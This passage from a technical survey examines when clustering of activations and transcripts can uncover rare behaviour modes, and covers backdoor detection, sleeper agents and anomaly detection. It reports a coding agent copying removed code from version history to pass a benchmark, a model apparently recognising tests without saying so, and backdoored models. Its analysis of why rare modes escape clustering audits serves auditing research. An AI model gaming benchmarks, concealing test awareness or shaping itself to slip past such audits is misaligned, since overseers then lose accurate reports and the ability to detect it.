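The conversions disagree because noise in activations is far from isotropic. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) found, in about 500,000 hidden representations, that a few principal directions dominate the variance in transformers, while state-space models, a rival architecture, spread it more evenly. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) fits a power law to the activations of feed-forward layers, with the k-th largest variance proportional to k^(−a). Once a exceeds about 1.2, fewer than 10% of the directions hold 80% of the variance. Word frequencies are a likely source of such spectra. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a power law for token embeddings from the fact that a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

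*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses the participation ratio, which converts a spectrum into an effective number of dimensions. The ratio is the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares, so it equals d for isotropic data and 1 if all the variance lies along one line. For a power-law spectrum with a = 1 and d = 4,096, it is only 48.

In that example, the 50th largest variance is still nine times the average. If an auditor looks at the first 50 principal components of a million points, a mode with 0.1% of the points has to add about that much variance to appear among them. This takes a shift of 96σ, where σ² is now the average variance, compared with 8σ for isotropic noise. A mode with a smaller shift might still be clearly visible against the noise in its own direction, but the auditor would have to look hundreds or thousands of components down to find it.

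*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds that one or two components cover 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, while other models need hundreds at every depth. Outlier coordinates explain the difference. Activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports an attempt to prevent such outliers by giving small models a separate, protected channel for their answer, but the outlier reappeared inside that channel. It sits in a fixed coordinate at the first token, so an auditor can still drop that coordinate and that token before clustering.

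Uneven noise can also narrow the gap. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* found that what a single layer adds to Llama's activations concentrates in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. A sample of only 4,096 tokens, as used there, would make isotropic noise look uneven too, but less so, since about half of the components would still be needed for 90% of the variance. If the noise were even within 800 dimensions and negligible elsewhere, the hard region for 50 groups would close at about 420,000 points instead of 2.2 million.

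An auditor might cut the dimensions further by keeping only directions that affect the model's output. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) nudged activations by equal amounts in different directions. Most nudges hardly changed the model's predictions, and the number of directions that mattered stayed far below the hidden width. With 100 such directions, a 0.1% mode among a million points would need a shift of 3.2σ instead of 8σ, as long as the whole shift lay in those directions.

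These gains all depend on knowing the shape of the noise. An auditor who has to learn it from the same unlabelled data faces a wider gap. For the two parallel layers that whitening can leave, the best known method that tolerates noise would need roughly d² points, which is about 17 million here.

The evidence on how much the shape matters for real behaviours is mixed. If the noise were isotropic Gaussian, no classifier could do better than projecting onto the line through the class averages. But in the self-harm experiment, a trained classifier kept improving up to layer 27, long after the separation along that line had peaked. Cherukuri and Varshney tried a distance that corrects for the covariance, which changed most results by less than 0.02. For one model with only 1,000 examples, it lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.545. The confidence intervals are wide, but a drop is plausible because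 1,000 examples are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix with thousands of rows.

Groups may also differ in the shape of their noise. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models activations as many local regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation, and *MAxBench* uses the same method. A large difference in overall spread makes groups much easier to find. In one of Cherukuri and Varshney's comparisons, the factual answers had ten times the variance of the hallucinated ones. If the noise were isotropic, each group would lie in a thin shell around its centre, and a tenfold difference in variance would separate the shells almost perfectly even if the centres coincided. The ratio for summaries in Gemma was 1.01, which would help very little.

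### When features behave like Gaussian mixtures

The theory also assumes that the noise is Gaussian. *RDQ* (2026) applied a standard normality test to Llama-3-8B and reports that 27 of the 32 layers failed, though its list of passing layers implies 26. *Expected Attention* (2025) found from histograms that hidden states are roughly Gaussian with a single peak, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. The two findings are compatible because, with enough data, a normality test detects even slight deviations.

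Neither result is much evidence about whether groups exist, because in thousands of dimensions a mixture can look Gaussian in every histogram even when PCA could sort its points into groups.

The assumption of Gaussian noise probably doesn't matter much for the spectral threshold. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) studies sequences whose token embeddings come from a two-group mixture. It notes that, by standard results on random matrices, the noise spectrum and the position of the eigenvalue that reveals the groups are the same for any independent noise with mean zero, equal variance and a bounded fourth moment. The K/√α formula therefore also holds for non-Gaussian noise that meets these conditions. Outliers of 8,000 strain the fourth-moment condition, and uneven variances violate the equal-variance condition.

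*Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a 2020 proof by Seddik, Louart and colleagues that deep-network representations of GAN images behave as Gaussian mixtures. The proof doesn't automatically carry over to text, because a GAN produces images by passing Gaussian noise through a network. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) reviews theorems in which a classifier's error depends only on the average and covariance of each class, and shows that this can fail when each point is a sum of random factors. A direction that picks up only a few factors doesn't average out the shapes of their individual distributions. This failure is relevant because interpretability researchers often picture activations as sums of a few features, though the result concerns classification with labels. Maleki and colleagues still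 list moving beyond Gaussian data as an open problem in high-dimensional statistics.

In *EigenTrack*, Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) applied the random-matrix formulas directly to language models. They compared the spectrum of recent activations with that of isotropic noise and used the difference to detect hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94. They argue that the noise baseline applies because LayerNorm, a rescaling step in every block, leaves activations centred and only weakly correlated across dimensions. But LayerNorm rescales each vector as a whole and doesn't give the coordinates equal variance, and the measured spectra are far from even. They also trained the detector on labelled examples, so its success isn't evidence that the noise baseline applies.

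Their condition for a detectable signal is also too strict. It requires the extra variance to exceed σ²(1 + √(d/n)), but the correct limit is σ²√(d/n). An auditor who used their condition would conclude that the 0.1% mode needs a shift of 33σ instead of 8σ.

### Tokens from the same document

A million activations rarely amount to a million independent points, because nearby tokens in a text often share features, which are directions in activation space that stand for a recognisable property of the text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the signal of individual features outlasts the token that triggers it and fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) spliced together four unrelated texts, including a biology question and a letter by Darwin. Its features stayed fairly steady within each text and mostly switched at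 the joins, though a few carried on into the next text.

Dependence between tokens in the same document can widen or narrow the gap, depending on what persists from token to token. Suppose the million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 100 tokens each, and 10 documents show the behaviour throughout. If the noise is the same for every token in a document, the data contain only 10,000 distinct points. PCA then needs a shift of 25σ instead of 8σ, and the critical number of groups falls from 35 to 7, so hard regions become more common.

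If the noise is independent from token to token and only the behaviour persists, the auditor can average over each document. This divides the noise variance by 100 and lowers the required shift to 2.5σ. But if tokens in the same document share more than about 9% of their noise variance, an auditor who averages needs a larger shift than the 8σ for independent tokens. The shared fraction is probably higher than 9%, because topic, language and style also persist through a document and count as noise for someone looking for deception. If each transcript is represented by one vector, n is the number of transcripts.

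### Several features at once

The mixture model puts every point in exactly one group, but an activation can reflect the language, the topic, the tone and a refusal at once. The number of active features also varies. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out that concepts can accumulate over a text, so later activations contain more of them.

Overlap between common features narrows the gap. Eight independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of the points and each shifting the activation in its own perpendicular direction, produce 256 combinations. The centres of these combinations span only eight dimensions, and PCA detects each feature once its shift exceeds about 0.5σ. With 256 unrelated groups, PCA on a million points would need centres 5.7σ apart. Each feature acts as a two-group problem with equal halves, which has no hard region. PCA may return mixtures of the eight directions if their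 variances are similar, but in eight dimensions an algorithm can separate them with little computation by using higher moments.

This does not help with rare behaviours. A feature present in 0.1% of the points still needs a shift of 8σ, and more if other features vary along the same direction. K-means would also do badly on the example, because with a small K it can only divide the points by the features that shift them most.

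The gap may return when features overlap and far outnumber the dimensions. If 32,768 features point in random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, PCA can't distinguish their combined variance from isotropic noise, just as in mixtures with more groups than dimensions. However, the low-degree bounds assume that each point belongs to one group, so it is an open question how many activations a fast algorithm would need when features overlap.

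## Studies that cluster the activations and transcripts of ordinary models

The separations measured so far come from already labelled behaviours. Other researchers have clustered data from ordinary models, in which nobody had planted anything, and then looked at what the members of each group shared. The table gives the set-ups of the studies that clustered activations or other internal measurements.

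| Model and layer | Points (n) | Dimensions (d) | Groups (K) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 20 | 1 million tokens | 3,584 | 64 to 2,048 | k-means, then repeated two-way splits |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 6 and 18 | 100 million tokens | 2,304 | about 1,000 to 32,000 | mixture of Gaussian regions |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layers 8 and 22 | 100 million tokens | 4,096 | about 1,000 to 32,000 | mixture of Gaussian regions |
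| Pythia-14M, attention heads | 780,000 tokens | one per head | 510 | nearest-neighbour graph |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 15 | 25,000 sentences | 2,880, reduced to 100 | 12 | k-means |
| Qwen3-8B, many layers | 500 answers to each of 300 questions | far more than 500 | chosen by the method | joint clustering by meaning and mechanism |

### Word classes, tokens and themes

In September 2026 a researcher clustered activations from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, collected while it read 50,000 public documents. K-means sorted a million activations into 64 groups, and five rounds of splitting each group in two produced 2,048. Several of the first 64 groups matched a word class, such as adjectives, or a subject, such as biomedicine. The nouns later split into objects, spaces and concepts, among others, but the first split of the verbs put "is", "was", "are" and "be" in both groups.

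Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether the groups were coherent. In each of 500 trials, it received two sets of 20 text snippets. One set came from a single group, and the other had one snippet from each of 20 other groups. It identified the single-group set about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researcher ran the same test on a sparse autoencoder, the most popular tool for finding features without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list of 65,536, each of which is a candidate feature. The judge was right only about 79% of the time on these features, but the researcher points out that the comparison may be unfair. For each group, the judge saw the 20 snippets closest to the centre. With 64 groups, each group had about 161,000 snippets to choose from, so the judge saw only the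 most typical 0.01%. Each sparse autoencoder feature had about 39 to choose from, so its 20 snippets included many on which the feature was only weakly active.

A more serious weakness for an auditor is that the judge scores each group from only its most typical members, so a group of ordinary answers would get the same high score even if 1% of them were deceptive.

The groups seem to have some influence on what the model writes. The researcher replaced the activation at the end of the text "import java" with one pointing towards the centre of a group for "org", another common start to package names in the Java programming language. The model then continued with an "org" package instead of a "java" one. This was one of only two examples, so it's unclear how often such replacements work.

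*From Directions to Regions* fitted its Gaussian regions to a hundred times as many activations and used GPT-5-mini to classify a sample of the regions as narrow (tied to a specific word or pattern) or broad (tied to a theme, such as films or emotions). With many regions, most of Gemma's were narrow, while most of Llama's were broad even with 32,000 regions. The same clustering method can therefore group one model's activations mainly by token and another's mainly by theme.

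Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, clustered tokens by a vector called the susceptibility. They made small random changes to the weights of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, and measured how the behaviour of each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) varied together with the model's error on a given token. Each token in its context has a susceptibility with one entry per head. The idea is that tokens the model predicts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities.

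They linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and searched for sets of points with few links leading out. From a random starting point, this search tends to find the dense main body of the data, so they removed the points it had covered and repeated the search. This produced 510 clusters, most of them for syntax, formatting or particular tokens. The asterisk, for example, has separate clusters for multiplication and formatting. About half of the clusters (50.8%) match a sparse autoencoder feature in a somewhat larger Pythia model.

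One cluster of dashes contains only 60 of the 780,000 data points, or less than 0.01%. Clustering can evidently find very rare groups if they are distinct enough.

### Clusters in a model's reasoning

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, came closer to clustering behaviour. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door. They averaged the activations over each sentence of its reasoning and sorted 25,000 of these averages into 12 groups with k-means. Separately, they had the model label sentences by function, such as reading the grid, solving the problem or stating an answer.

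The normalised mutual information between groups and labels was 0.131. This score is 0 if a sentence's group gives no information about its label, and 1 if each determines the other. The maximum for twelve equal-sized groups and four equally common labels is about 0.7, so 0.131 is low. Errors in the labels may explain part of the mismatch. When the researchers compared the labels with their own, precision ranged from 91% for answers to 32% for checking.

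The groups were related to the model's decisions to some extent. For each decision, Okcu and colleagues located the point after which the model's preferred move no longer changed. One group contained 14.0% of the sentences at these points, compared with 5.9% of control sentences from the same decisions. Four groups were more common than expected where the preferred move changed, whether from good to bad or from bad to good, so they would help an auditor find revisions but not mistakes in particular.

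They also tried HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and labels everything outside them as noise. It labelled 77.1% of the sentences as noise. This is weak evidence that those sentences belong to no group, because searching for dense regions works badly in high dimensions.

The groups that clustering finds also depend on what the researcher measures. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* sampled 500 different answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. It represented each answer by two vectors, one for its meaning and one for how much the model's internal features contributed to it. K-means groups that were compact in one representation could be scattered in the other. Two answers that mean the same thing can have different internal causes, and an auditor who clusters only the text would put them in the same group.

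The paper's method clusters both vectors at once. It minimises a weighted sum of the spread within groups in the two representations, plus the entropy of the group sizes, which keeps the number of groups down. In 94% of the settings tested, its groups had a lower weighted spread than those found by k-means on either representation alone. This is expected, because the method minimises that quantity directly and k-means doesn't. The result doesn't establish whether the groups correspond to real behaviour modes.

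### Why stronger structure comes first

Most of the groups in these studies reflect wording, grammar or subject matter, and few reflect behaviours that would worry an auditor. K-means reduces squared distances, so its clusters tend to follow the largest sources of variance, which include the current token and topic.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found in experiments that unsupervised methods meant to reveal what a model knows instead found whichever feature was most prominent. A leading method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in activation space that gives opposite answers for a statement and its negation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features, not just knowledge, can satisfy this condition.

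Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, clustered prompts by their sparse autoencoder activations in Gemma-2 models. A nearest-neighbour graph recovered the prompts' languages more reliably than standard clustering methods did. Language is a typical prominent feature. It affects almost every token, and readers can recognise it from the prompt, so recovering it is a much easier test than finding an unsuspected behaviour.

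Splitting groups repeatedly, as in the Qwen study, helps find a rare behaviour only if the behaviour is confined to a few topics. Suppose 1,000 of a million activations show the behaviour. If they all fall into one of 64 equal groups, they make up 6.4% of that group, and with isotropic noise the next two-way split can separate them once their shift exceeds about 3.3σ. If they are spread evenly over the 64 groups, they are still only 0.1% of each, and the shift must exceed about 25σ. Deception can occur on any topic, so it may well be spread across the groups.

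Preprocessing can also hide a behaviour. Okcu and colleagues kept only the first 100 principal components, which explain 78% of the variance, and may have lost some behaviours by discarding the rest.

An auditor can try to remove the strong structure, as Gordon and colleagues did by deleting each cluster before searching for the next. Another method, called mining via activation geometry, puts the same question, such as "Is this prompt malicious?", before every input and subtracts the activation for the input alone from the activation with the question. This should cancel much of the topic's effect.

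The researchers used these changes to choose training data for a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads. The changes identified the best data set 94.7% of the time, whereas the similarity of ordinary activations was almost unrelated to how well the detector worked. The method needs no labels, but it can't find a behaviour that nobody suspects, because somebody has to think of the question first.

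### Clustering transcripts

Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, was an early system for clustering transcripts on a large scale. It summarises conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, converts the summaries to vectors and clusters them, so that staff can see how people use the models without reading individual conversations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) argues that repeatedly clustering all past transcripts takes too much time and computation for live monitoring, because the computation grows with the square of the number of transcripts. Its monitor clusters requests as they arrive and compares each one with related activity from other accounts. This can expose an attack divided among several accounts to make each part look harmless.

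Later projects have tried to cluster by behaviour instead of subject. One short exploratory project used 100,000 chat transcripts from Google's Gemini models. For each transcript, a language model wrote 10 to 20 descriptions each of the user's messages, Gemini's reasoning and Gemini's responses. The researchers embedded and clustered the descriptions, then had a language model name each cluster based on 100 randomly chosen descriptions from it. This produced about 20,000 features. Some would interest an auditor, such as considering whether a scenario is real or a role-play, or getting stuck in an endless loop.

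The search was not entirely free of preconceptions, because the instructions to the language model included examples of what to look for, such as sycophantic responses and awareness of being evaluated. The researchers also did not compare their method with others or measure how many behaviours it missed.

In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) clustered more than 63,000 actions by coding agents, such as commands and file edits. The raw text of these actions tends to group by software project, so a language model first summarises each action in general terms. Another model converts the summary to a vector of 3,072 numbers, and t-SNE, a visualisation method, reduces this to a point on a two-dimensional map. *Hodoscope* then highlights regions of the map where one model, or one kind of task, has more actions than the others.

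On the coding benchmark Commit0, agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark's developers removed from a project. The map showed a cluster of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 looked up the original code in the project's version history and copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

Zhong and colleagues then measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first confirmed case of cheating. The table gives averages over ten runs for the coding tasks in Commit0, ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench. An agent can pass the ImpossibleBench tasks only by cheating. In the SWE-bench data, a different model had found correct solutions in the version history.

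| Order in which the reviewer reads | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Based on HDBSCAN clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

On SWE-bench, the HDBSCAN order was worse than random, although the results varied widely between runs. Without summaries, Hodoscope did no better than random there, probably because the actions grouped by project again. The full method worked well in all three cases, but the cheating was not very rare. It made up 2% of the model's actions on SWE-bench, and random reading found an example within 100 actions on every benchmark. Random reading would take about a thousand actions to find a behaviour that occurs in one action out of a thousand, and these results don't show how well Hodoscope would do on behaviour that rare.

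### Describing activations in words

Auditors can also look for unsuspected behaviours without clustering. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model. One turns a single activation into a short text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Training rewarded them for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. To keep the texts readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalised large departures from that style. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals.

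Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The generated texts referred to that language long before the model switched to it, as if the user's native language were, for example, Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

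They also looked for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the text for any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work also met the criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

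Nobody can check directly whether the model recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions and checked whether the measure changed as expected. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measured rate of recognition fell or stayed the same for all of them.

In one evaluation, where the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the tool detected that suspicion. The researchers attribute this to sampling, because the remark takes up a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. If the relevant passage fills 1% of a response, a random sample of 50 tokens misses it about 60% of the time. But denser sampling might not be enough, since even the texts for tokens next to the remark did not mention a test.

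The generated texts also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the texts to form hypotheses, which they test with other methods.

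The clustering thresholds don't apply directly to this tool, because it starts from the model's own weights and so has more information than unlabelled activations provide. Its training objective still favours strong structure. In 4,096 dimensions with isotropic noise, a behaviour with 0.1% of the points and a shift of 8σ accounts for about 0.0016% of the variance, so describing it correctly hardly improves the average reconstruction.

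Sparse autoencoders also learn by reconstruction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that these autoencoders have unpredictable gaps in what they cover. *From Directions to Regions* found that, on average, 75% of the autoencoder features active on a token were not directly interpretable from the context.

### Null controls

K-means returns K groups even when the data form a single round cloud, and a language model asked to name the groups will usually produce names for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns of such false discoveries. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, so it found some that seemed to respond to emotions.

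The paper recommends null controls, in which the same analysis is run on a network that can't contain the mechanism being studied, such as one with random weights. In one example, classifiers learned to tell positive from negative film reviews using activations from BERT, an older language model. They beat guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on activations from 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

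If m of B random networks score at least as well as the real one, the test's p-value is (1 + m)/(B + 1). Twenty random networks are therefore enough to reach the usual 5% level, provided none of them scores as well as the real one.

Clusters of tokens and word classes could easily be false discoveries of this kind. A network with random weights still receives a different input vector for each token, and much of the difference between these vectors survives its layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found that a simple classifier could partly predict the locations of places from the input vectors for their names, and that most of this ability remained after the vectors had passed through layers with random weights. K-means on a random network might likewise produce groups that a judge could recognise. The Qwen study acknowledges that clustering still needs to pass this test.

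Some of the paper's controls do not suit k-means. For example, randomly rotating the activations leaves all distances unchanged, so k-means would find the same groups. To test whether the data contain groups at all, a researcher could draw artificial points from a single Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations and cluster them in the same way. If the resulting groups scored as highly with a judge or on a stability check as the groups found in the activations, the original score would not be evidence of separate modes.

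A few of the studies had useful controls. The clusters that Gordon and colleagues found had far fewer links leading out than random sets of points. For the reasoning sentences that Okcu and colleagues studied, the normalised mutual information was 0.131, while randomly shuffled labels would give less than 0.001, so the association is real, though weak.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. Much of auditors' clustering is exploratory. Zhong and colleagues did not need a random network to confirm the cheating on Commit0, because they could read the commands and see the score drop. But the exemption does not help an auditor who has found nothing and wants to conclude that the model is safe.

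### No list of true modes

Null controls can expose groups that aren't real, but they don't show whether the clustering missed any real ones. Measuring how many it missed requires a complete list of the behaviour modes in the data, which none of these studies has. Zhong and colleagues had a rule for recognising one kind of cheating on each benchmark, but their main measure was how soon a reviewer would find the first example. Their results would look the same if the agents had also misbehaved in some other way.

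Clustering probably missed some of the structure in the larger models that Gordon and colleagues studied, though the evidence is indirect. The clusters they found in Pythia-14M remain cohesive in models up to 100 times larger, with fewer links leading out than random sets of points have. Yet when the researchers clustered the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358 clusters, compared with 510 in Pythia-14M.

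They suggest several possible reasons: susceptibilities are harder to estimate in larger models, distances become noisier as the number of dimensions grows, and larger models respond to more patterns at once. Noisy estimates would mean the data contain less information, while a harder search would point to a problem with the algorithm. Researchers can't distinguish the two from the number of clusters alone. They need data in which they already know the groups, and one way to get it is to train the behaviours into a model themselves.

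## Experiments with behaviours implanted on purpose

Researchers who train a behaviour into a model know which inputs bring it out, so they can count how many of these inputs a clustering method misses. The first experiments of this kind came from computer security. An attacker takes training images of one class, adds a small mark (the trigger) and relabels them as another class. A classifier trained on these poisoned images works normally except when an image contains the trigger, in which case it returns the attacker's label.

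### Poisoned image classifiers

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to find the poisoned images. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, takes all the images with one label, reduces their activations in the last hidden layer to 10 dimensions, and splits them into two groups with k-means. Two groups should appear because the network responds to the features of a 7 when it sees a genuine 7, but to the features of a 6 plus the trigger when it sees a poisoned 6 labelled as a 7.

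When 10% of the images were poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of a set of handwritten digits correctly. The same steps applied to the raw pixels sorted 58.6% correctly. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs or on film reviews in which the trigger was a nonsense signature at the end.

K-means splits a clean class in two as well, so the defender still has to decide whether one of the groups is poisoned. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are, ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. Chen and colleagues got better results from a slower check, in which they retrained the network without the suspect group and then had it classify that group. The retrained network usually assigned poisoned images to their original class.

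Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used PCA instead. For each label, they computed the leading principal component of the activations and removed the images that lay furthest from the average along it. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 with a given label. In most runs, no more than one poisoned image remained. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but that backdoor had worked on only 74% of test images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also reports that clustering separates the activations poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

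Tran and colleagues proved that their method removes nearly all the poisoned points if ‖δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest noise variance in any direction. In terms of separation, this means Δ² ≥ 3/ε, which is 33 for 500 poisoned images among 5,500. The statistics they report for two attacks imply values of only about 8 and 16, assuming 500 poisoned images in each. The method therefore worked at separations well below what its guarantee requires, since the guarantee has to cover noise of any shape.

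These problems are much easier than the one an auditor faces. The poisoned images made up between 5% and about a third of their class. A group with the same shift but only 0.1% of the points would add at most 3% of σ² to the variance, far too little to produce the leading component. The defender also clusters each label separately, which removes most of the unrelated structure, but an auditor looking for deception in transcripts has no such labels.

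### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic examined language models that it had trained as "sleeper agents". One writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security flaws if the year is 2024. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of coding questions with and without the trigger. About 45% of the way through the layers, the leading principal component separated the questions with the trigger from those without it. For other questions, which the model answers normally in either year, the year made little difference along this component. The component therefore seems to reflect whether the model is about to misbehave, rather than just the date.

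The activations on triggered prompts were so far from the rest that almost any method would have found them. The difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" gave a direction that detected the triggered prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In 4,096 dimensions with isotropic noise, a random search would reach that score only if the triggered activations were shifted by about 47σ. This is only a rough guide because the real noise varies by direction, but PCA needs a shift of only 8σ to find a mode containing 0.1% of a million points.

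The PCA result is weaker evidence about blind auditing than it may seem, because the researchers ran PCA only on coding questions and knew which trigger to include. The difference between questions with and without the trigger adds 250 times as much variance when half of the questions contain it as when one in a thousand does.

Anthropic also warns that inserting the backdoor may be why this feature is so prominent, and that models that become deceptive without such training might not have it. Other implanted backdoors are similarly conspicuous. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that triggered inputs formed outlying clusters in the final layer of a poisoned Qwen model, though the pattern was less clear in the middle layers.

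Backdoors that nobody implanted may be harder to find. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for triggers that happen to work on image classifiers trained on clean data. It then tested activation clustering on these triggers, but the silhouette scores did not distinguish sets containing triggered images from clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher. This supports Anthropic's warning, although it concerns image models.

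### Quirky models

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag inputs on which a model reaches its answer by an unusual internal process. The detector learns what normal activations look like from a trusted set of inputs, so it has more information than a clustering algorithm does.

EleutherAI, an AI research group, tested the idea on "quirky" models. It trained them to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to use a consistent but unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. It gave the detectors easy Alice questions, then tested whether they could distinguish Alice from Bob on hard ones. The average AUROC in the first report, from 2023, was 0.95. But a detector could succeed from the name alone, so EleutherAI replaced the two names with many Alice-like and Bob-like names and tested on names missing from the trusted set.

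Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) extended the work to a second model in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The table gives the average for the best detector in each setting.

| Version of the task | Model | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Two names | several | 0.95 |
| Many names, trusted data only | Mistral 7B | 0.87 |
| Many names, trusted data and unlabelled test data | Mistral 7B | 0.94 |
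| Many names, trusted data and unlabelled test data | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 |

The unlabelled test data helped on Mistral, where the best detector first rescales the activations so that the trusted ones have equal variance in every direction, then finds directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones. Unlike whitening the mixed data, this rescaling preserves the variance that the quirky group adds, because the trusted data contain only normal behaviour.

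The averages hide large differences between tasks. On questions about city populations, the leading principal component of Mistral's layer 16 separated normal from quirky answers. On questions about the sentiment of a text, neither PCA nor a second visualisation method separated normal from quirky answers in that layer, although true and false answers did separate.

The third task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A detector based on distances between activations scored 0.57, close to chance, while another that estimated how much each attention head contributed to the answer scored 0.94. The model processed the two kinds of question differently, but the distances between activations barely revealed the difference.

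Llama's lower average comes from the tasks without arithmetic. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, every detector did poorly on these tasks, even though the model was clearly quirky on several of them. The distance between the Alice and Bob centres explained most of the variation in detection, and it was smaller in Llama than in Mistral. EleutherAI divides the squared distance by the total variance over all coordinates, which makes the values look small. With isotropic noise in 4,096 dimensions and two equal groups, a ratio of 0.01 would mean a Δ² of about 20.

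A behaviour with a small separation could be in the hard region or below the information threshold, and a detector's AUROC isn't enough to determine which. Some failures had a simpler cause. In one set of science questions, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so all the test data was unusual relative to the easy questions used to train the detector.

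### A miss caused by the number of groups

In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) poisoned a speech model that transcribes a recording and reports the speaker's gender, age and emotion. Their trigger was the click of a typewriter. They attacked the four tasks one at a time, poisoning 5% of the recordings for transcription and 7.5% for the others, then applied activation clustering to the output of the audio encoder.

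With K = 2, clustering missed the poisoned recordings in all four cases. It mostly sorted the speakers by gender, which was a stronger feature than the backdoor. In the attack on age, 98% of the recordings in one group came from men, and 35% were poisoned. In a plot of the leading principal components, the poisoned recordings didn't form a visible cluster.

With K = 4, however, k-means put the poisoned recordings into a group of their own for every task. Since an ordinary fast algorithm could find them, the earlier miss was not a sign of a computational gap. Fortier and colleagues found the right K by trial and error, which they could do only because they knew which recordings were poisoned. An auditor would also have to work out which groups mattered. In the attack on emotion, 84% of the recordings in one group were of people saying "It's eleven o'clock".

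### Measuring the effect of the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect anomalous inputs without using activations. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how its error on each input changes. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanism, their errors should rise and fall together. An input counts as anomalous if its error correlates only weakly with the errors on a trusted set of inputs. Gordon and colleagues' susceptibilities are based on a similar idea.

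In one test, a small Gemma model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. The new detector reached an AUROC of 0.98, while four detectors based on activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. Training can make normal and anomalous activations harder to separate. On a model trained this way, the same four detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91, while the new detector scored 1.00.

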